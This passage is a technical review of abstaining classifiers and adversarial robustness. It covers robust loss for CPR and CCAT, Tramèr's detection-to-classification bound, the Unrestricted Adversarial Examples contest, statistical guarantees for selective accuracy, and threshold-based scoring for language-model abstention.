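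The table gives total robust loss on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training designed to balance robustness against accuracy on clean images. "Threshold" means the classifier abstains when its softmax score is low.

| Method | 8/255, free abstention | 8/255, step loss, α₀ = 0.1 | 8/255, straight ramp | 16/255, free abstention | 16/255, straight ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, threshold | 50.0% | 50.1% | 51.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
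| TRADES, threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.7% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| CCAT | 72.3% | 100% | 99.2% | 91.2% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 43.3% | 43.3% | 46.4% | 82.9% | 84.9% |
| TRADES, CPR | 42.9% | 42.9% | 45.7% | 78.1% | 80.0% |

Counting abstentions on the smallest changes as errors barely affects the loss for adversarial training, but it raises CCAT's loss at the smaller limit from 72.3% to 100%. CPR has the lowest loss at that limit under all three rules. With TRADES, CPR abstains on almost the same share of clean images as the threshold does (9.57% against 9.59%), so its lower loss doesn't come from abstaining on more of them.

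Chen and colleagues say that CPR reduces total robust loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% in relative terms. The 7.3% reduction is from 84.9% to 78.7%, under one of the ramp losses at the larger limit. CPR still fails on more than three quarters of the images in that setting.

CPR looks worse when every abstention counts as an error. TRADES without abstention has a standard robust error of 51.3% at 8/255. Adding CPR lowers the error to 42.9% if abstaining on altered images doesn't count as an error, but raises it to at least 54.1% if abstaining always does.

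The contrast is much larger on MNIST with changes of up to 0.3. TRADES with CPR has an error of 4.2% if abstentions never count as errors and at least 99.6% if they always do. TRADES alone has an error of 10.7%. An attacker can make CPR abstain on nearly every digit, much as with CCAT, but needs larger changes. If abstentions count as errors only for changes of up to 0.06, CPR's loss is 4.3%.

With a straight ramp, CPR has a loss of 29.2% on the same test, compared with 9.5% for TRADES with an ordinary threshold. Chen and colleagues report that CPR also does worse than TRADES with a steeper ramp. They explain that MNIST digits with small changes are easy to classify correctly, while CPR tends to reject those with larger changes.

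These results also depend on the strength of the attacks. TRADES with CPR had 61.5% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack alone. An attack designed to get past CPR's check reduced that to 57.2%, and a better one might reduce it further. CPR also makes every prediction slower, because it runs its own attack first.

### When a fallback is cheap

If the operator has a safe and inexpensive fallback, only confident errors matter, so the error rate in the ten-input table is 40%. If each abstention counts as a fifth of an error, the classifier's four abstentions under attack add 0.8 to its four errors, which raises the rate to 48%.

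Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) defend this view with three examples in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. A content-moderation system can send a doubtful picture to a human reviewer, a face-recognition gate can ask for a second form of identification, and a self-driving car can make a safe stop.

The argument against counting an abstention as an error is strongest for the gate. An impostor who triggers a request for a second form of identification gains nothing, and a genuine user loses a few seconds. The argument is weaker for the car, because an attacker may want the car to stop. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that rejects an altered "speed limit 60" sign and then needs a person to set the speed.

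Even a fallback that uses few resources has limited capacity, so leaving abstentions unpenalized is reasonable only if the fallback would still work when the attacker triggers it as often as possible.

The classifier also can't identify which abstentions will go unpenalized. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, study how much this matters for a learner that receives T inputs one at a time, mostly from a fixed source, though an attacker may insert others. The learner gives a label or abstains, and is then shown the true label but never the input's source. Every wrong label counts as an error, while an abstention counts only if the input came from the fixed source.

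A learner that knows the ordinary source can keep its expected total error on the order of log T for a given class of rules. Edelman and Goel prove that a learner that doesn't know the source must sometimes make on the order of √T errors, even for a very simple class.

Their proof divides the stream into about √T blocks that look equally plausible. Only one randomly chosen block contains ordinary inputs, and the attacker imitates them in the others. An abstention therefore has about a 1 in √T chance of counting. The attacker also arranges the labels so that answering has an expected error of the same order. Over T inputs, the expected total is on the order of √T whatever the learner does.

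Abstention can still help. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, Edelman and Goel give a method whose total error over T inputs grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the error per input shrinks over time. Earlier work showed that correctly labelled but maliciously chosen training points can defeat any learner of such rules that cannot abstain. However, the attacker in that work could use many points to cause an error on one particular test input, whereas Edelman and Goel count errors over the whole stream. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) sets a stricter goal for a similar problem, limiting abstentions while allowing no wrong labels.

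### Does abstaining make robustness easier?

Tramèr proves a limit on how much easier it can be to notice that an input is suspicious than to label it correctly. Any classifier that is robust with detection at distance ε can be turned into one that never abstains and is robust at distance ε/2, although the new classifier may be extremely slow.

Call the original classifier the detector. It is robust on a test input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the right label or abstains. The new classifier handles an input z as follows:

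1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If the detector abstains, search every point within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return the label of that point.
3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on x and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach z. If the detector accepts z, the label must be right, because z is within ε of x.

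If the detector abstains on z, the search will always find an accepted point, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find another accepted point x′ first, but x′ and x are each within ε/2 of z, so x′ is within ε of x. Since the detector accepts x′, its label for x′ must be right too.

The new classifier is therefore right on every z within ε/2 of x, and it never uses the random label there. This holds for each test input on which the detector is robust, so the new classifier's robust error at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's robust error with detection at ε. The search doesn't require knowing x or its label.

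The proof has to count abstaining on a clean input as an error. Otherwise, a detector that rejected every input would count as robust, and the search for an input it accepts would find nothing.

Tramèr compares the result to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can also correct half that number by choosing the nearest valid message, because its valid messages must be far enough apart.

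Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it abstains whenever it gives some point within ε/2 of the input a different label from the input. If an attacker moves x by up to ε to reach z, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is robust within ε/2 of x. The detector accepts z only if z has the same label as the midpoint, so any label it gives z is correct.

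This second construction loses accuracy on clean inputs because the detector also abstains on those near the decision boundary. CPR works on the same principle but searches a smaller area and uses a quick attack instead of checking every point. Chen and colleagues show that if every clean input is correctly labelled and at least 3ε/4 from the boundary, a detector that abstains only within ε/4 of the boundary still gives the right label after any change of up to ε/2. Larger changes, up to ε, can cause an abstention but not a wrong label.

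### Testing published claims

Tramèr's proof gives a quick way to check whether a reported result is plausible. Suppose a new detector claims 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255. That result would imply a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. At the time, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. Either the detector implies an unrecognized breakthrough in classification, or the attacks used to test it were too weak.

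He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. The claimed figure for one detector was 75% on CIFAR-10 for ℓ₂ changes of up to 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that distance. For another, it was at least 74% on MNIST for changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could turn one digit into another.

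Most of the papers didn't report robust error with detection, so Tramèr estimated it by adding the share of clean inputs the detector rejected, the share of attacks it missed and the error rate on clean inputs. For one CIFAR-10 detector these were 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The sum can count the same input twice, so the robust accuracy claimed for the detector may have been higher than 56%.

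He describes the implied robustness as far beyond the best known, but the gaps vary. One ImageNet detector's results implied robustness of at least 7%, against 5% for the best classifier, which would be only a small improvement. The large gaps arise mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Other researchers later broke several of these defences with stronger attacks.

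CPR passes the same test. Its 57.1% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 implies a slow classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% that was already possible.

A claim can fail the test and still be true. The classifier in the proof may have to search an enormous number of points for each prediction, so it could exist but be impossible to run in practice. Tramèr's suspicion also depends on the assumption that more computing power at prediction time wouldn't make today's classifiers much more robust. He cites evidence that a lack of training data, rather than computing power, limits robustness. For example, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. He doesn't claim that this is proof, and a method that used long searches to improve robustness would undermine the test.

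The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so that two steps of ε/2 can't move an input further than ε. The usual size measure for an adversarial patch, a sticker that covers part of an image, doesn't have this property, so the result doesn't apply to patches.

### Abstention with a guarantee

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no permitted change can succeed on certain inputs, so weak attacks can't inflate their scores. In Tramèr's comparison on CIFAR-10, a certified classifier that always answers reached 39% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The detector handled changes about twice as large at nearly the same accuracy, as his proof suggests. At the same limit of 8/255, the option to abstain added only four percentage points.

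*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) gives a guarantee for altered copies of training images that the classifier mislabels. With at least a chosen probability, either the classifier abstains or the change was larger than a calculated minimum.

Zhang and colleagues aim for a guarantee that covers every successful attack within the limit. They use the margin, the gap between the network's largest output and its second largest. If the outputs can't change faster than some rate L as the input moves, an ℓ₂ change of size r can alter the label only if:

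margin before the attack + margin after the attack ≤ √2 × L × r

With L = 1 and a limit of 0.5, an altered input whose label has changed has a margin of at most 0.71. A classifier that abstains whenever the margin is 0.71 or less rejects every successful attack, but it also rejects every clean input with a margin that small.

For most ordinary networks, the provable limits on L are too high to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate L separately around each input. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee doesn't apply. On CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every successful attack tested within the limit, and between 62% and 82% of those attacks met the condition for a formal guarantee. Checking that condition requires the original image, so an operator who receives only the altered one can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

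One of these detectors also rejected 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 0.5. Adversarial training reduced that to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks. Since robust error with detection counts abstentions on clean images as errors, it would be at least 93.6% for the original detector and 32.2% for the adversarially trained one, however many attacks they caught.

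## What did the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest require?

In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest for classifiers that tell birds from bicycles. A classifier could abstain on every attacked image but would lose after a single confident error. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, gave the goal as "zero confident classification errors". A classifier needed 100% selective accuracy on anything an attacker sent and a minimum coverage on clean images.

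### The rules

Under the proposed rules, a defender submits a model that outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and may use any method to decide when it abstains. Attackers receive the trained model and all its code. They win if they find an image that clearly shows one of the two objects but that the model labels as the other.

An attacker may submit any image, whether by altering pixels, rotating a photograph, or trying ordinary photographs until one fools the model. To show how little a norm bound covers, Brown and colleagues compared all possible images of 229 by 229 pixels with those close to one of 40,152 test images. They allowed 256 values for each pixel, of which about 32 count as close to the original. By this count, at most one image in 10^47,354 is within the bound. (The paper prints 10^4,494, which doesn't match its formula.) The figure exaggerates what an attacker gains, because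 nearly all the other images are meaningless noise, but they also include many bird photographs that don't resemble any particular test image.

Half of the prize money goes to the first defence that survives 90 days. Days count only while a smaller prize is on offer for breaking the defence. A review board chooses which defences get such a prize, or a team can put up the money itself and get it back if nobody breaks the defence. The other half goes to attackers. The organisers publish each week's attack images, and every new defence has to withstand all previously published images, so the test gets harder over time.

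Under this standard, a model that fails on one image in a million attempts is eliminated, just like one that fails on most of them. The contest can't rank two broken models, as an error rate could, but nobody can improve a model's result by adding easy images to the test set.

If a defense survived for 90 days, nobody who tried would have found an error, but its true error rate could still be above zero. Survival would also depend on how hard people tried. Brown and colleagues had not settled the size of the prize, and each team could submit at most ten images a day.

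### How human judges fix the label

To label an attack image, the organisers would ask at least three paid workers whether it contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. Workers can answer each question with "definitely yes", "definitely no", or one of two unsure options. A definite answer also means the worker is confident no other worker would disagree.

An attack counts only if every worker answers "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other. The object must also fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off at the edge. It can be real or a photorealistic rendering, but not a toy or a painting.

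These conditions exclude some obvious tricks. A bicycle with a picture of a bird stuck to its frame is not a valid attack, because the questions also cover depictions. Brown and Olsson give a bird riding a bicycle as an example of an ambiguous image, and an aerial view of a park as one where the answer isn't obvious.

The task had to be unambiguous because a single error eliminates a defence. If reasonable people could disagree about an image, the winner would depend on whose opinion the organisers accepted. A single wrong label could also eliminate a good model. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that "no confident mistakes" may be achievable only on unambiguous tasks.

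Requiring unanimity favours the defender. If each of three workers independently hesitates over 5% of clear images, the contest throws out about 14% of valid attacks. The review board would reduce this problem by rechecking every rejected image before paying the main prize. Defenders could also appeal against an image the workers had accepted.

Brown and colleagues wanted a task that people find easy and that a classifier can do perfectly on clean images, but that still requires machine learning. If a short hand-written program could solve it, as with reversing a string, defenders would avoid machine learning, and nobody would learn from the contest how to secure machine learning systems.

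### Three versions of the entry rule

To keep out models that always abstain, the organisers planned to test each defence on a private set of clean images, the eligibility dataset. The paper states the requirement in three ways:

- Section 4.2 says that models must reach "80% accuracy" on the set.
- Appendix B.2 says that a model may abstain on only 20% of the set.
- Appendix C.3 asks for "perfect accuracy on 80%" of the set.

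These are different rules. The table applies them to four hypothetical models and a set of 1,000 images.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | 80% accuracy | At most 20% abstentions | Perfect accuracy on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 800 | 200 | 0 | pass | pass | fail |
| Guesses at random | 500 | 500 | 0 | fail | pass | fail |
| Careful | 800 | 0 | 200 | pass | pass | pass |
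| Slightly more careful | 790 | 0 | 210 | fail | fail | fail |

The model that always answers passes the first two rules despite making 200 confident errors, while the slightly more careful model makes no confident errors but fails all three rules. Random guessing also passes the second rule.

Two of the wordings need interpretation. In the first, accuracy has to mean the share of all 1,000 images that the model labels correctly. If it meant selective accuracy, a model could qualify by answering only ten images and getting eight right. In the third, the 80% has to mean the images that the model chooses to answer. Otherwise, the model that always answers would pass, because it is perfectly accurate on the 800 images it gets right.

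Under this reading, the third rule requires at least 80% coverage at 100% accuracy, and any model that meets it also meets the other two. This reading also fits the contest's general principle that a model must never be wrong when it answers.

The difference between the three rules would have affected who could enter more than who could win. An attacker could use an ordinary photograph to break the model that always answers, because that model mislabels a fifth of them. For a model that makes no errors, the three rules are equivalent, since its accuracy over the whole set equals its coverage. That may be why "Unrestricted Adversarial Examples" uses them interchangeably. Its appendices were also a snapshot of a draft that was expected to change. But anyone who uses the rule in another evaluation has to choose one wording, because the first allows a selective accuracy of 80% and the third requires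 100%.

The 20% allowance is less strict than Tramèr's robust error with detection, but it would still exclude a model that rejected as many clean images as Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained detector did on CIFAR-10.

The contest sets no minimum coverage for the images that attackers send. A model could therefore win by answering only photographs that closely resemble those in the eligibility dataset and abstaining on everything else. Brown and colleagues accepted this, although such a model would be of little use on unusual photographs. To prevent defences from learning to recognise the eligibility images themselves, they kept the set private and reserved the right to run further tests.

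A defence also had to process at least one image per minute on a specified graphics card. That leaves time for a quick check such as CPR's small attack on each input, but not for the exhaustive search in Tramèr's proof.

### The warm-up

Before the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks:

- The spatial attack tries a grid of rotations and shifts. It supplied 1,000 images.
- SPSA estimates how small changes to the image affect the model's output, without using the model's internal workings. It supplied 1,000 images within an ℓ∞ limit.
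- The boundary attack needs only the model's decisions and moves along the decision boundary. It supplied 100 images within an ℓ₂ limit.

The project's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, has a scoreboard that gives accuracy at 80% coverage. It also includes a test on common corruptions. The four main entries for birds and bicycles were:

| Defence | Date | Clean | Corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
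|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on bird and bicycle images | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 (Zhang and Li) | January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Qin and Uesato) | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two ResNets are the organisers' own undefended networks. The ImageNet network classified every clean image correctly and remained accurate under rotations and shifts, but SPSA reduced its accuracy to 1.6%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Withholding its least confident answers did not help, because it assigned high confidence to its wrong answers.

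The organisers tested a small adversarially trained network on a similar task with two classes of handwritten digits. It scored 19.6% against SPSA and 0% against the other two attacks. An undefended network scored 0% against all three.

Fifteen months after the warm-up opened, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% in every column. Uesato had led the paper that the organisers took the SPSA attack from, so at least one of the model's designers knew that attack well.

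### Eighty percent of which images?

The organisers don't state on the repository's front page whether the 80% coverage refers to clean or attacked images, and the score can change completely depending on which they mean.

Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 attacked images right. The evaluator sets a confidence threshold that accepts 80% of clean images, but only 50 attacked images reach it. The model gets 45 of them right, so its accuracy on those is 90%. If the evaluator instead accepts the 800 attacked images with the highest confidence, accuracy can't exceed 300 out of 800, or 37.5%.

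The first method fits the contest's rules better because it lets a model abstain on any number of attacked images. The second requires a model to answer 80% of them and gives no extra credit for abstaining on the rest.

The published evidence is mixed on whether the threshold for 80% coverage was set on attacked or clean images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, reports 95% accuracy "on the adversarial test data" at 80% coverage. This matches TRADESv2's lowest score, the 95.0% in its boundary column. The phrase suggests that coverage refers to attacked images, but it would also naturally describe accuracy on attacked images with a threshold set on clean ones.

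The other results in the boundary column, however, suggest that the evaluator did not accept exactly 80 of the 100 attacked images. If it had, each correct answer would be worth 1.25 percentage points. Three correct answers would give 3.75% and six would give 7.5%, but no number would give exactly 4.0% or 8.0%. This is weak evidence, because the scores may be rounded to whole percentages.

The uncertainty affects even the perfect scores. If the 80% refers to attacked images, Qin and Uesato's model could have mislabelled up to 200 of the 1,000 SPSA images and still scored 100%, provided those were the images it was least confident about. If the threshold came from clean images, the model made no confident errors on any of the attacks, but it might have answered only a few of the attacked images.

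The TRADES paper also shows why the human judges matter. Its examples of attacked bicycle photographs have obvious features of a bird, although the model still correctly labels them as bicycles. If the model had mislabeled them, workers in the full contest might have found some of the images ambiguous, and those attacks would not have counted. The warm-up had no such check on each image.

### Why beating fixed attacks was not enough

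Brown and colleagues ran the warm-up to test their software and to see whether any defence could beat even these attacks. They expected many entries to succeed through features, intended or not, that worked only against the chosen attacks.

To show this, they built what they called an uninteresting defence, which stops both SPSA and the boundary attack without making the underlying network more robust. It adds random noise to each image and replaces the network's graded outputs with all-or-nothing ones. The noise keeps shifting the decision boundary slightly, so the boundary attack can't follow it. The all-or-nothing outputs usually stay the same when the image changes slightly, so SPSA can't estimate which direction to move in.

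Both features make the images that fool the network harder for two particular attacks to find, but neither removes those images. An attacker with the complete model could search for them on a copy that has the original outputs and no noise. The defence doesn't help against the spatial attack, which needs no guidance because it tries each rotation and shift in turn.

All-or-nothing outputs also give every prediction the same confidence score, so accuracy at 80% coverage depends entirely on how the evaluator breaks the ties.

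In the full contest, attackers could study each defence and design an attack for it. They would probably soon have broken any defence whose weaknesses the three standard attacks had simply missed.

### Did the contest take place?

The organisers planned to open the contest once someone had conclusively beaten the warm-up. In a status note from April 2020, they wrote that Qin and Uesato's model had "claimed to solve the warm-up", and that they were checking the claim with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. The note appears in a copy of the repository's front page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

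As of December 2025, the code published by Brown and colleagues had last changed on 17 September 2020. It had also moved from Google's account to that of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. There is no known announcement that the contest opened, awarded a prize or was cancelled. It probably never ran, in which case no defence faced the 90-day test.

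## How should an accuracy threshold be stated, and what shows that it is met?

Qin and Uesato's model scored 100% in every column of the contest's warm-up results. This is an observed accuracy, the share of correct answers on a particular set of images. A guaranteed accuracy is a claim about inputs the classifier hasn't seen, so it needs a margin for sampling error and an assumption about where those inputs will come from.

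If a classifier mislabels five of the 1,000 test inputs that a threshold accepts, its observed selective accuracy is 99.5%. But a classifier with a true selective accuracy of 98.95% would do at least this well about one time in twenty, so the test doesn't show with 95% confidence that the accuracy is 99% or more.

### A guarantee for a chosen error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv designed a procedure that chooses a threshold and gives a guarantee with it. The user picks a target risk r*, which is the highest acceptable error rate among accepted inputs, and a failure probability δ (delta), which is the acceptable chance that the guarantee is false. The aim is:

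Pr(true selective risk > r*) < δ

The procedure needs a trained classifier and m labelled examples that were not part of its training data. It works as follows:

1. Sort the examples by confidence score and set the threshold at the middle of the list.
2. Count the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true selective risk.
4. If b is below r*, lower the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise, raise it. Then return to step 2.

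Each round halves the part of the list left to search, so the search takes K rounds, where K is log₂ m rounded up. The bound b is the solution of:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / K

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors among n accepted inputs if the true error rate is b. If the true error rate were above b, the probability of k or fewer errors would be below δ / K.

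Dividing δ by K corrects for the number of thresholds tried, because each one is another chance for a lucky result. For the five errors in 1,000, a single threshold fixed in advance gives a bound of 1.05% at δ = 0.05. Searching 5,000 examples for that threshold would have meant trying 13 thresholds, and the bound would be 1.45%.

A binary search can miss the largest coverage that meets a target, as the ten-prediction example showed. Here that mistake only reduces coverage, because Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds for every threshold the search tries. However, the procedure returns the last threshold it tried, even if its bound is above the target, so the user has to check the bound.

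Their best-known result is for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With a target risk of 2% and δ = 0.001, the chosen threshold accepted 59.4% of the test images, and the top-5 error rate among them was 1.89%. A prediction is correct under this measure if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. When only the first guess counted, coverage at the same target was 25.9%.

The published figures don't support a guarantee with 99.9% confidence. The threshold accepted about 14,800 of the roughly 25,000 images used to set it, with about 269 errors (1.81%). Geifman and El-Yaniv report a bound of 2.00%, but their formula gives about 2.3% for these counts when δ is divided among 15 thresholds. Even for a single threshold fixed in advance, the 2.00% bound would hold with only about 95% confidence. The result on the separate test images suggests that the true error rate is close to the target, but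 not that it is almost certainly below it.

### Choosing the threshold on the test set

Suppose a confidence score is useless, so every prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong whatever its score. If an evaluator ranks 1,000 test predictions by this score, an average of 19 correct predictions will come before the first error. The evaluator can then nearly always find a threshold that meets a 99% accuracy target, and might report 100% accuracy at 1.9% coverage. On new inputs, the same threshold would give 95% accuracy.

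The evaluator chose that threshold because the errors in this test set happened to fall below it, but the errors in the next set will fall elsewhere. The effect is strongest when the target is strict and the accepted set is small, because moving the threshold past one or two errors then changes the result.

One of Geifman and El-Yaniv's results shows the direction of the bias. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, they set a threshold for a target error rate of 2%. The error rate was 1.19% on the images used to set the threshold and 1.87% on separate images. These rates correspond to about 12 and 20 errors, so some of the difference may be chance. At several looser targets, the error rate was slightly lower on the separate images.

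The usual remedy, as in *ShiftGuard*, is to train the classifier on one set of examples, set the threshold on a second and measure the result on a third.

### When the test finds no errors

If a classifier makes no errors on n accepted inputs, and the evaluator fixed the threshold in advance, the equation for the bound becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so:

b = 1 − δ^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and b is roughly 3 / n.

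| Accepted inputs, all labelled correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 800 | 0.37% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

An evaluator needs 299 accepted inputs without an error to show that selective accuracy is at least 99%. If the classifier accepts 60% of its inputs, the evaluator needs a test set of about 500. With one error among the accepted inputs, the evaluator needs 473 of them instead of 299.

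A perfect warm-up score is stronger evidence when it covers more images. If the 80% coverage referred to attacked images, Qin and Uesato's model got 800 SPSA images and 80 boundary-attack images right. Both scores are 100%, but the first is consistent with an error rate of up to 0.37% and the second with one of up to 3.7%. Showing that a classifier fails on fewer than one input in a million would take about three million accepted inputs without an error.

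### What the bound assumes about future inputs

All these bounds assume that the test inputs and future inputs are drawn independently from the same source. An attacker violates this assumption by deliberately choosing unusual inputs.

A classifier that confidently mislabels one photograph in every thousand has a 74% chance of getting through 299 test photographs without an error. Such a result would correctly show that its selective accuracy on such photographs is at least 99%. But an attacker who finds one of the mislabelled photographs can send it repeatedly, and every answer will be wrong.

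A bound can still be useful in a test under attack if the evaluator fixes the attack before running it on randomly drawn images. The bound then applies to the same attack on new images from the same source. Each test input needs to come from a different image, because 1,000 altered copies of one photograph are not 1,000 independent inputs.

The bound applies only to the attacks that were tried. CCAT's error on SVHN, for example, was much higher when Chen and colleagues used a stronger attack. Testing more images with the original attacks would have made the original figure more precise, but it wouldn't have revealed the additional errors under the stronger attack.

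A threshold can also fail without an attack, when the texts come from a different source. In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, Schmaltz (2025) had two language models, Phi-3.5 and Mixtral, judge whether texts were positive or negative, and accepted answers with a softmax score of at least 0.95. Accuracy on the accepted texts was 93% for both models on film reviews, but only 78% for Phi-3.5 and 68% for Mixtral on social media posts. Both models' scores still met the 0.95 threshold on at least 96% of the posts, so an operator who monitored only coverage would not have noticed the drop in accuracy.

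### Accuracy within each class

An overall accuracy target can hide a complete failure on a rare class. If a scanner accepts 990 harmless bags and ten dangerous ones, and labels them all "safe", its selective accuracy and its precision for the label "safe" are both 99%. But its accuracy is zero on the dangerous bags, which are the ones an attacker would send.

Schmaltz therefore requires the target accuracy to hold among the accepted inputs with each predicted label, which tells a user how far to trust that label. It must also hold among the accepted inputs in each true class, which would expose the scanner's failure. The next table gives results for the social media posts with a target of 95%.

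| Model and method | Posts accepted | Overall accuracy | Labelled negative | Labelled positive | Truly negative | Truly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, softmax | 96% | 78% | 70% | 99% | 100% | 54% |
| Mixtral, softmax | 99% | 68% | 61% | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Mixtral, VBLL | 12% | 96% | 79% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Mixtral, SDM | about 2% | 95% | 94.9% | 96% | 94.9% | 96% |

VBLL is a method that allows for uncertainty in the weights of a network's last layer. It meets the 95% accuracy target overall, but about a fifth of the posts it labels negative are actually positive. Overall accuracy is still high because most of the posts it accepts are positive ones that it labels correctly.

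SDM, Schmaltz's own method, changes the softmax so that confidence also depends on the training data:

score for class i = (2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) / Σ꜀ (2 + q)^(d·z꜀)

Here zᵢ is the network's raw output for class i. To find q, the method goes through the training examples from nearest to farthest from the input and counts how many in a row have the input's predicted label and were themselves predicted correctly. As the distance to the nearest example grows, d falls from 1 to 0, so an input unlike anything in the training data gets the same score for every class. The method then uses separate labelled data to find a minimum similarity and a threshold for each class, and it abstains on every input if it can't find thresholds that meet the target.

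On film reviews, SDM accepted about 68% of the texts with Phi-3.5 and 74% with Mixtral, and it was right on 99% of those it accepted. It rejected nearly all of the social media posts. This avoids most confident errors, but the fallback then has to handle almost every post.

The accepted sets are also too small to show that the target is met. The 94.9% for Mixtral corresponds to 37 right answers out of 39, so the error rate could be as high as 15%. In a fact-checking test with 245 statements, SDM with Phi-3.5 accepted about 29 and got them all right, but its error rate could still be as high as 9.8%. Showing 95% accuracy takes 59 accepted inputs without an error. SDM also labelled all the accepted statements "true", so the test doesn't measure how reliable a "false" label would be.

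Class-wise accuracy targets need much more data than overall ones. To show 99% accuracy for one class with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 299 accepted inputs from that class, all classified correctly. To show it for ten classes at once with the same overall confidence, the evaluator needs 528 error-free inputs per class, or 5,280 in total.

The same problem arises with groups of people. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* that abstention may reduce errors only for the majority group, which widens the gap between groups while overall selective accuracy improves. If a target is meant to protect each group, researchers have to state this and report each group's accuracy and coverage.

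### A threshold written into the question

An evaluator can also include the threshold in a language model's instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine of ten popular benchmarks mainly grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore scores at least as well as one that admits uncertainty. The paper proposes telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points.

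If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is zero when p = t, positive when p is above t and negative when it is below. Since abstaining scores zero, the model should answer only when p is above t. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t, except that the cost now appears in the question.

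| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if p = 0.8 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | abstain |

Kalai and colleagues state a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model would break even by answering when its probability of being correct is 67%.

Other papers use different scales for the same rule. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A later journal article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, according to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The break-even point is the same each time, but the scores aren't comparable.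 On the journal article's scale:

score − t = coverage × (selective accuracy − t)

A model that always abstains scores t, so another model beats that score only if its selective accuracy is above t. Moon reports that the four frontier models in the journal article abstained more often as t rose, but all scored below t at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. Their selective accuracy was therefore below the stated target at both thresholds.

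A model may not follow a stated threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of t = 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, though a higher threshold should never lower it. The models responded to the option to abstain but hardly at all to the threshold. An evaluator who tested only t = 0.75 might have mistaken the 91% rate for caution.

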